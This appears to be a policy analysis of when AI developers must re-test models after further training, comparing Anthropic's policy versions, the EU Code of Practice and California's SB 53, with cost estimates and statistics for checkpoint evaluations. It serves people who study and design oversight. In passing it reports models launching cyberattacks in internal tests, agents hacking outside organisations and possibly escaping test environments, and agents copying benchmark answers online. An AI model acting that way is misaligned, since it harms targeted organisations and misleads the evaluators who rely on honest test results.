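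Anthropic's analysis of misalignment can still cover hacking. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent security incidents, including one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. An analysis of misalignment catches a model that attacks systems by itself, but is less suited to one that behaves well and would still be very useful to a criminal.

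### A two-month math run under each version

Suppose Anthropic has just published the results of a full assessment of a model. It then trains the model only on math for two months, using 1% of the computation used for its original training. This makes the model better at hacking and somewhat better at biology, but nobody knows this yet.

| Version | If Anthropic releases the model | If only staff use it |
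|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Tests due by month 3 | Tests due by month 3 |
| 2.0 | Full assessment due around month 6, unless early results or the Responsible Scaling Officer call for one sooner | The same |
| 3.4 | Analysis at release if Anthropic finds the model significantly more capable; otherwise in a later Risk Report | Analysis within 30 days of a finding that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research; otherwise possibly none |

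Version 1.0 gives the most dependable result, although the public could have used the model for a month before the tests were due. Anthropic was concentrating on biology and self-replication, so it might still have missed the gain in hacking. Under Version 2.0, the run would count for only two of the six months needed to require a full assessment, so the model might have been on sale for four months before one was due.

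Version 3.4 could have the shortest wait of the three if staff recognise the change before release, and the longest if they do not. A Risk Report covers models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date would miss the report, and the next one might not appear for another six months. The public could therefore have the model for about seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it.

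The versions differ most on models that Anthropic does not release. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 applied to models whether or not Anthropic released them. Under Version 3.0, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports cover internal models only when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Version 3.4 instead compares internal models with models Anthropic has already analysed, and limits the relevant risks to misalignment and automated research. At a minimum, reports under Version 3.4 cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

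Those are sensible priorities for a model that only employees can use, and a math run might well improve its ability to do AI research. But attackers could steal the weights. Anthropic recognised this in 2023, when it distinguished the risks of releasing a model from the risks of possessing one. Under Version 3.4, a math run that made an internal model much better at biology would not by itself require a new analysis, even though the model would be just as useful to a thief as a released one.

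The internal rule has some effect in practice. According to SC Media, Anthropic's August report described two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement, though a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. A routine update to an existing model would attract much less attention than a new model in heavy use.

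The case on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also depends heavily on capability tests. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly with scale. METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. A case based on limited capabilities gets weaker whenever training makes a model more capable, so Anthropic needs new capability results after a substantial run even if the model's behaviour seems unchanged.

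Anthropic has started to add checks that are not in its policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If Anthropic decided that an update needed no new analysis, these evaluators could question the decision in time to change it, whereas readers of a published report could not. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps later.

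The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. That is enough time for automated tests in every hazard domain and perhaps some targeted follow-up. But Anthropic has 30 days after identifying the risk to publish its analysis of a riskier internal model, so the model could already be helping to build its successor when the analysis appears. An existing model given two more months of math training might not count as a new frontier model, in which case the wait would not apply.

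## What European and Californian rules require after a model is updated

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both apply to updated models, and companies can't rewrite these laws as they can their own testing policies. Neither law gives a number for how much a model must change before its developer has to test it again. The EU's rules are much more detailed than California's about what the developer must do once it decides a change is large enough.

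The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which independent experts wrote. Signing is voluntary. The list of signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, which must show that it complies in another way.

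### Four risks, whatever the training

The Code requires developers to assess every covered model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer must assess all four even if the latest training consisted only of math. For each risk, it must write scenarios of how harm could occur, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

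The Code largely determines which domains developers must cover, but it gives them more freedom over how deeply to test each one. They need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. After training a model further on math, a developer could rerun its hacking tests and keep the results of an older manipulation study, if it can explain why those results still apply.

A full assessment takes a lot of work. Testers must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker to draw out the model's abilities, and independent outsiders must normally test it too. The Code suggests that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Developers have good reason to want a less demanding way to handle small updates.

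### Whether later training makes a new model

Under the Code, a developer must complete a full assessment before it first puts a model on the market. If the same developer later trains the model further on math, this rule does not apply again, however much the model improves, because the training does not create a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to its model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. The developer must still keep assessing the model's risks.

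The Commission uses a different test when another company does the training. That company becomes responsible for a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25, and a math run of 10^23 operations would be 1% of that threshold.

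Fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original computation can still change a model's capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on a legal blog, mentions cases in which the effect was rapid and material. Surge AI's short coding run also substantially improved Kimi K2.7 Code, another company's model. The European Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of changes above the one-third mark. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is a heavy demand if anyone can download the weights.

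Models that only staff use are harder to classify. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But a further-trained version of a model already on the market is part of that model's lifecycle. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others.

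The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Lighter tests at trigger points

Since an update is not a new model, the developer needs another way to notice that the model has become more dangerous. The Code requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout the model's life. These can depend on factors such as time, training computation, the stage of development or who has access to the model. The developer chooses the trigger points and must justify them in its safety framework, which it must give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

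Whether a developer tests a model after a math run depends on the trigger points it chooses. Testing at the end of every post-training run would always include math runs, but a developer that waits for total computation to double would almost never test after one. Waiting for a doubling would be hard to justify, but the Code does not rule it out. OpenAI's governance framework is looser still, since it states only that the company may run such tests.

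If the lighter tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident suggests a problem, the developer must test more widely or more deeply, or start a full assessment.

### When the developer must update its report

Every developer that follows the Code sends the AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities "through further post-training". The update requires a full assessment, and the developer must finish both before releasing the changed model.

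This rule is broader than Google's, because a change in propensity alone, such as a new habit of cheating on tests, can be enough.

The Code does not define "materially", but the developer's first report can make the word more precise. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which the developer's explanation would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ. A developer planning a math run should therefore have told the AI Office roughly what to expect. It could also have committed to a new assessment if, say, the model solved more than 2 of 13 realistic hacking challenges. The AI Office could check such a condition, but the Code does not require developers to be so specific.

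Developers must also update the reports on their most capable public models at least every six months, even if nothing seems wrong. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

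The first exception is stricter than OpenAI's version, which covers models whose capabilities have not *materially* changed. Under a literal reading of the Code, any model that has become better at math does not qualify for this exception. But the six-month rule covers only a developer's most capable models, so it does not protect against gains in the smaller ones.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

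The third exception matters most for a math or code run because it allows some change. The developer compares the update with a safe reference model, which will often be the version before the run. The reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a system card, could meet the first requirement on its release date alone.

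Samwald and colleagues set three conditions in Appendix 2.2, which the developer applies to each risk separately:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the update to cause harm.
2. The update scores no higher than the reference on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
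3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

An updated model that meets all three conditions for a given risk does not need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-month update. To claim the exemption, the developer must still run benchmarks that meet the Code's standards for full model evaluations. Quick tests at a trigger point don't have to meet those standards, so their results may not support the exemption.

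The second condition is the most concrete of the three but difficult to apply. Suppose a developer runs eight independent benchmarks on an update that is exactly as capable as its reference. Each score is about equally likely to rise or fall by chance, so the probability that none rises is only

0.5^8 ≈ 0.004

If the developer allows a margin of one standard error on each benchmark, the update passes all eight about 25% of the time. With two standard errors, it passes about 83% of the time.

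A wider margin also makes it easier to miss a real gain. On a benchmark of 200 questions where both versions score about 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a margin of two standard errors is almost 10 points, which is hardly negligible. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions, a lot for a light-weight benchmark. The Code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty. An imprecise benchmark should therefore make the exemption harder to claim, but the Code does not explain how to combine the two margins.

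Two versions can also score the same because a benchmark is too easy, as Cybench was for Mythos Preview. To prevent this, the Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art.

### A code-trained update that improves only at programming

Suppose a developer takes a released model that has had a full assessment, trains it further on code, and compares the new version with the old one. The score on a programming benchmark rises from 60% to 72%, while the scores on tests of biology, hacking, manipulation and loss of control do not change.

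| Risk | Does the update qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Probably | Flat scores, and little reason to expect a new route to harm |
| Harmful manipulation | Probably | Flat scores, and programming seems barely relevant |
| Cyber offence | Doubtful | Better programming could help the model write exploits |
| Loss of control | Doubtful | This risk includes AI that improves AI, which takes programming skill |

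For the two doubtful risks, whether the update meets the second condition depends largely on which benchmarks are "relevant". If only hacking tests are relevant to cyber offence, it does. If programming tests count too, a gain of 12 points is too large to fall within a margin of error, and the developer would have to argue that it was minor and did not materially increase the risk. The Code's list of sources of risk omits programming but includes tool use, long-term planning and the automation of AI research, all of which a demanding programming benchmark may measure.

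The third condition applies even on the narrow reading. The developer knows that the two versions differ in programming skill, and it should reasonably foresee that this might make the update better at hacking. A good answer to this concern would be that the update scored no higher on hard hacking tests, where the model had plenty of room to improve; the same result on easy tests would not be enough. Such a result on hard tests is possible, since Irregular found no improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2-Codex.

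The update would therefore probably keep its exemption from outside testing for weapons and manipulation, but should lose it for hacking and loss of control unless the evidence is strong. It would also lose the six-month exception, which requires it to qualify for every risk. This is sensible because it directs outside testers to the domains where training on code is most likely to have changed the model. But a developer that read "relevant" narrowly and ignored the third condition could exempt the update completely.

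### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and may use these powers if discussions are not enough.

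The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), a summary of press reports, lists the main topics as protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, responses to their safety recommendations, and monitoring after release.

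In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases raise the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test environment, which could matter if a checkpoint causes harm before its developer has released any version of the model.

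None of the reported requests clarifies when further training is a material change, which benchmarks are relevant or how wide the margin may be. Answers to the questions about outside evaluators could eventually show how often developers claim the exemption. In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, the safety chapter's drafters had asked the AI Office to keep adding compliance guidance as the technology develops.

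### A proposal for two kinds of trigger

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published an outside expert's proposal that could help define a material change. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) recommends combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. The proposal is for deciding which models pose a systemic risk in the first place, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

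Vanschoren argues that a highly capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and that a model below the frontier on general tests may still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon. Code World Model shows why the second point matters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so its 32 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens of early training required roughly

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24

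operations. That is a quarter of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and a short coding run would barely change it. A safety benchmark could reveal a dangerous gain in such a model that a count of operations would miss.

To limit costs, Vanschoren would reserve the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. For updates, this could have the same weakness as Google's procedure, which depends on general scores. It would be safer if a higher hacking score could also trigger further testing, even when general ability had not changed.

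Vanschoren considers safety benchmarks for cybersecurity quite mature and those for manipulation still at an early stage, and warns that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms. A combined trigger would therefore work best for hacking, which is also where one is most needed when a model is trained on code.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

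Such a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer's own published framework determines which assessments it carries out, since SB 53 does not prescribe the tests. A framework that requires little testing of updates will therefore lead to a thin report.

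The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report. A developer could count every post-training run, or only those that raise a hazard score by some amount. The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer can choose the rule but can't ignore it after an inconvenient result. If the rule is vague, though, a violation will be hard to prove.

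SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of harm than the EU Code. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that a model contributes to by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation is not a separate category. Further training on code that made a model better at helping human hackers might not affect any of these risks, though the EU Code would require the developer to consider it.

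Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models used inside the company. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. They could cover a math-trained model that is never released to the public, but only if the developer has assessed it.

### Flexible wording and self-judgement

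Samwald and colleagues give several reasons for wording the Code flexibly. Methods for testing and controlling these models are still developing, so a fixed procedure could prevent a company from using a better one. Scrutiny should also match the risk, and developers should not have to repeat work that is still valid.

Fixed triggers and benchmarks in companies' own policies have already become outdated, and regulators usually take longer to change a rule than AI companies take to release a model.

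One objection to these rules is that developers end up judging their own updates. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies still partly decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public system for classifying such choices, which would make them visible without telling companies what to choose.

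This objection is strong for the public, which usually learns nothing when a company decides that an update needs no new assessment. It is weaker for the AI Office, because the Code requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to provide that information on request. The AI Office could ask a company for a list of every update it released without a full assessment, with the scores before and after training and the reason it considered the change immaterial. Comparing answers from several companies would show whether they use "material" in roughly the same way, and would give the AI Office the examples it needs to write clearer guidance.

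## The cost of testing many domains at every checkpoint

The EU's Code lets developers choose when to run their lighter tests. Based on public prices, a frontier developer could probably afford automated tests in every hazard domain at every checkpoint. Expert studies, delays and false alarms cost much more, so they are the main reasons to be selective.

### What the tests cost

Computing costs are the best documented publicly. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to work through a task. They made 21,730 attempts, at about $1.84 each. Costs vary widely around such averages. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that on one set of 50 software problems, the cost per problem ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software that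 connected it to its tools.

Those benchmarks cover coding, science, web browsing and customer service, not hazards. The best public data on the cost of hacking tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost $6.12. AISI does not specify whether these prices cover one attempt or all five. At that price, running all 70 tasks with Opus 4.6 would cost about $1,060 if it covers all five attempts, or about $5,300 if it covers one.

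Longer attacks cost more. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, lists prices for several AI research tests.

| Test | What the price covers | Cost | Source |
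|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software problems | Median $163, maximum $1,600 | Ndzomga |
| GAIA | One agent on 165 general-assistant tasks | Median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| RE-Bench | Hardware for one pass through seven AI research tasks | $140–$840 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers, with grading | About $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
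| AISI's simulated networks | One run of 100 million tokens by Opus 4.6 | About $85 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | One successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra | Median $168 | Constantin |

Most of these prices are for outsiders. A developer testing its own model pays only for hardware, so it probably pays less.

AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy 12 times. Repeating those 12 runs at each of 20 checkpoints would cost about $40,000 at the median price. The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so the tests would cost less than 0.1% as much as the original training. If a math run cost 1% as much as the original training, the same tests would cost 4–8% as much as the run, which is noticeable but affordable. For small models, testing many checkpoints can cost more than pre-training did, according to Perlitz and colleagues, whom the article cites.

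Building the tests takes much more staff time than running them. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that, before they built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a week of one person's time. Running attempts in parallel then cut the testing time from weeks to hours. But a person or another model still has to read the records. The records from Kapoor and colleagues' tests showed that agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and that a flaw in one agent's software had invalidated results they had already paid for.

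Biology can take the most effort to test in depth, because a model's good score on written questions doesn't show that it could help a novice do the laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a later trial of whether models help novices in the laboratory, and METR (2026) published the reflections of a researcher who helped run it. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks over eight weeks, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. There were 39 sessions of four hours each, so full attendance would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. Repeating the trial for 20 checkpoints, one after another, would take about three years.

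Smaller studies are still slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that such studies can take months to plan and run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used no laboratory but still needed ten people without scientific backgrounds for two months, plus 47 with technical backgrounds, most of whom completed one task each.

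The delay from testing depends partly on how long a single attempt takes, since a developer can run attempts in parallel but can't shorten any one of them. If training paused at each of 20 checkpoints for as long as GPT-6 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy, the pauses would total five weeks. Training can continue during the tests, but the model will have changed by the time the results are ready.

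AI companies publish test scores but rarely what the tests cost. There seem to be no public figures for the pay of in-house testers, the fees of biologists and security firms, the cost of idle hardware, or the revenue lost when a release is late. For instance, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026, but not its cost. Companies also don't publish how often their screening tests raise false alarms, so outsiders can only estimate what false alarms cost.

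### A formula and an invented example

A simple formula gives the cost of testing during a run:

cost = K × Σ_d (n_d × a_d × p_d) + E

K is the number of checkpoints. For each hazard domain d, n_d is the number of tasks, a_d is the number of attempts at each task, and p_d is the price of one attempt. The symbol Σ_d means the sum over all domains. E is the fixed cost of expert work, which depends on how many expert studies the developer commissions.

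Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints during a math run and considers five domains. The numbers below are invented, though the prices for cyber offence and AI research are close to public figures.

| Domain | Tasks | Attempts at each | Price per attempt | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 70 | 5 | $3.00 | $1,050 |
| AI research | 10 | 5 | $40.00 | $2,000 |
| Biology and chemistry | 300 | 5 | $0.30 | $450 |
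| Manipulation | 100 | 5 | $1.00 | $500 |
| Loss of control | 100 | 5 | $2.00 | $1,000 |
| All five | | | | $5,000 |

A full test of one domain consists of these automated tasks and a week of expert work costing $40,000. The developer also has a cheap screen for each domain, with half the tasks and two attempts at each, so screening all five domains costs $1,000. Each screen has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the math run does not change any dangerous capability.

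| Plan | Computing | Expert work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests of every domain at every checkpoint | $100,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,100,000 |
| Screens at every checkpoint, with a full test of a domain after each alarm | $25,000 | $200,000 | $225,000 |
| Full tests of every domain at the end only | $5,000 | $200,000 | $205,000 |

In the first plan, experts account for about 98% of the cost. They would also need 20 weeks if they worked on all five domains at once, so the developer would have to either pause training or continue far past the tested checkpoint before getting the results.

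The second plan costs only 10% more than testing once at the end, but nearly all of its total cost comes from false alarms. The developer runs 100 screens, expects five false alarms and pays about $41,000 to investigate each one. It can avoid most of this expense by following each alarm with the full automated test in that domain, using fresh attempts, and calling in experts only if that test also raises an alarm. If the second test also has a 5% false-alarm rate, experts investigate only one false alarm in twenty, and the expected total falls to $35,000.

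The developer would still have no in-depth evaluation of the model it releases. Adding one at the end brings the total to $240,000, or 17% more than the end-only plan. Under this plan, the developer might catch a gain in the first week of the run instead of the last, which matters most if staff are using the checkpoints in the meantime.

### How large a change must be to stand out

The example assumed that the screens work, but small tests are very imprecise. Suppose a model solves 25% of 40 hacking tasks, as Code World Model did on Cybench. If we treat each task as an independent draw, the standard error of the score is

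√(0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points. Comparing two checkpoints combines the errors of both scores, which makes the standard error of the difference about 10 points. For a change to stand out at the usual 5% level, it must be 1.96 times that, or about 19 points. The second checkpoint would have to solve 18 tasks where the first solved 10.

A developer that cares only about rises can lower the bar to 16 points and keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%. But the test will miss a real gain exactly as large as the bar about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. With the bar at 19 points, the true success rate would have to rise from 25% to about 53% for the test to detect the change four times out of five, so a model could become considerably better at hacking without setting off the alarm.

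Long attacks are even harder to measure because testers can run fewer attempts. On The Last Ones, AISI's two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview differed by 30 percentage points in success rate, but with only ten attempts each, the standard error of that difference was about 21 points. If the success rates stayed the same, AISI would have needed about 20 attempts per checkpoint for the difference to be twice its standard error.

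Running many tests creates the opposite problem of false alarms. With a hundred independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to set each test's false-alarm rate at about 0.05%. On the 40-task test, this would raise the threshold from 16 points to 32. The developer would then miss more real gains unless it also made the tests more precise.

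If the developer compares every checkpoint with the same earlier version, and that version happened to score low when tested, every later checkpoint will look improved, causing repeated false alarms. The remedy that takes the least compute is to give the earlier version many more attempts than any single checkpoint gets, since the developer runs them once and uses the result in all twenty comparisons.

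### Getting more information from the same tasks

The 19-point bar assumes that the two checkpoints face unrelated tasks. If they attempt the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task, which removes the part of the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose the newer checkpoint solves six tasks that the older one failed, and fails none that the older one solved. The score has risen by 15 points, which is below the bar. But if nothing had changed, each of those six switches would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way is only

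2 × 0.5^6 ≈ 0.03

so the rise would stand out after all. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses paired differences of this kind to analyse 58,197 results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in order to find out how to choose a coding agent when testing itself has a limited budget. A developer choosing between two explanations for a checkpoint's score has much the same problem.

More attempts at each task reduce the noise further. Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 40 tasks, never solves 25, and solves the other 10 half the time. Only the results on those 10 can change by chance. A paired comparison can then detect a change of about 11 points with one attempt at each task, or about 5 points with five attempts, which cost five times as much. The developer could save most of the extra cost by repeating only the 10 uncertain tasks and occasionally rechecking the rest.

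Repeating the tests also shows whether a model has become more reliable, which seems to be the main effect of math and code training. But according to the Hugging Face article, running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000. Repetition also can't show that the 40 tasks represent hacking in general, even if it measures the model's success on them precisely.

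A third source of information is the order of the checkpoints. If ability rises steadily, the developer can fit a straight line through all the scores instead of comparing only the first and last. For K equally spaced checkpoints, each with a standard error of σ, the standard error of the line's slope is

σ √(12 / (K(K² − 1)))

With 20 checkpoints and an error of 7 points at each, a developer could detect a total rise of about 10 points over the run. If it compared only the first and last checkpoints, the rise would have to be 19 points to stand out. A developer that already screens every checkpoint needs no extra tests to get this precision.

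The line detects sudden jumps poorly. If the score stayed flat for 19 checkpoints and then rose by 30 points at the last one, the fitted line would show a total rise of only about 8 points, too small to stand out. The developer should therefore also compare each new score with the earlier version's score.

### Smaller test sets and shorter attempts

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help a developer choose which tasks to keep. In its simplest form, the chance that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

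p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of solving it, because the information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. If training raises ability by 0.4 on the log-odds scale, the success rate rises from 50% to 60% on a task of that difficulty, but only from 5% to 7% on a much harder one. A developer looking for small gains should therefore spend most of its attempts on tasks that the model already solves about half the time.

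Ndzomga applied this idea to eight agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had solved 30–70% of the time. Where enough such tasks existed, this removed 44–70% of each benchmark and barely changed the agents' ranking. Simple question sets can be cut much further. According to the Hugging Face article, one method reduced MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

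A reduced set of tasks ranks models well but is much worse at predicting their scores on the whole benchmark, especially when the software around the model changes. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability, which a capability threshold requires. The method also needs results from five to ten earlier agents, and a large jump in ability can make the selected tasks obsolete.

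The filter's worst drawback for testing dangerous capabilities is that it removes the hardest tasks. A developer that had applied it after GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy would have dropped that test as uninformative, just before AISI found that both Astra models could solve it. A task that no earlier version has solved is useless for ranking those versions, but it is very useful for detecting a new capability because even one success is unlikely to be luck, so the reduced set should keep a few such tasks.

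Testers can also save money by stopping attempts early. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200. It describes a program that predicts from the first steps of an attempt whether it will succeed, and ends the attempt once the prediction is certain enough. In tests on agents the program had not been trained on, it saved many steps while largely preserving the agents' scores.

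Further training on code may change the pattern that the predictions depend on. Kimi K2.7 Code became better at finishing nearly complete work, and OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's progress in hacking to its ability to keep working for longer. If the program was trained on attempts by agents that rarely recovered from a bad start, it could stop a newly persistent model just before it succeeded. Letting a random tenth of the attempts run to the end would show whether the predictions still hold.

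These methods also reduce only the computing bill. In the worked example, removing 70% of the tasks would save at most $70,000 out of $4.1 million. The methods are worth using mainly because the developer can spend the savings on more attempts.

### Starting with cheap tests

Developers save more by deciding when to involve experts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, sets two groups of limits based on low-cost benchmarks, one for general ability, including math and programming, and one for weapons, cyber offence and AI research. A model needs only low-cost tests as long as it stays below every limit and has no special training on chemical or biological data. If it exceeds any limit, the developer begins thorough evaluations.

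This rule suits a benign-domain run better than an average of general scores does, because a high math score alone triggers the thorough evaluations. The template leaves the limits blank, so the protection depends on how low the developer sets them. The template also helps much less once a model has passed the limits, as every frontier model would have. The developer must then repeat the thorough evaluations after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months, as Anthropic once did, and a short math run could easily start and finish between two evaluations. METR partly covers this gap by asking developers for a written argument, before they scale up a leading model's training, that the model will not reach a dangerous level.

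The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar progression that also works for frontier models. Developers can begin with part of a benchmark and run the rest if the first results are close to a level of concern. A modest gain need not lead to an in-depth evaluation when scores are far below that level, but small gains near it deserve more attention because it is hard to tell how much a higher score adds to the real danger. Many developers also decide in advance how large a gain must be, or how much time must pass, before they run a fuller assessment, which stops them from adjusting the rule after seeing the scores.

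A partial benchmark can miss a gain because it may leave out the skill that improved and because its score is less precise. With 10 tasks instead of 40, the standard error of a 25% score doubles to about 14 points. Scoring partial progress would help, since a model that completes eight steps of an attack instead of four has improved even if it fails both times. The Forum notes that such scores might give earlier warning.

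The Forum also suggests running the most demanding simulations periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, then applying the results to similar models. A developer could rely on one large laboratory trial for a year and use biology questions to compare each checkpoint with the models in the trial. This avoids repeating an eight-week study, but it assumes that a given score on the questions still corresponds to the same amount of help for a novice. Math training could weaken that relationship if it makes a model better at answering test questions but no better at explaining a procedure to a novice.

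### Spacing the tests

Neighbouring checkpoints are usually so similar that testing both adds little. A developer can instead space its tests by the largest gain it thinks plausible. Suppose a model is 20 points below its alert threshold, the test could understate its ability by 8 points, and training adds at most 2 points per checkpoint. The model might then reach the threshold after

(20 − 8) / 2 = 6

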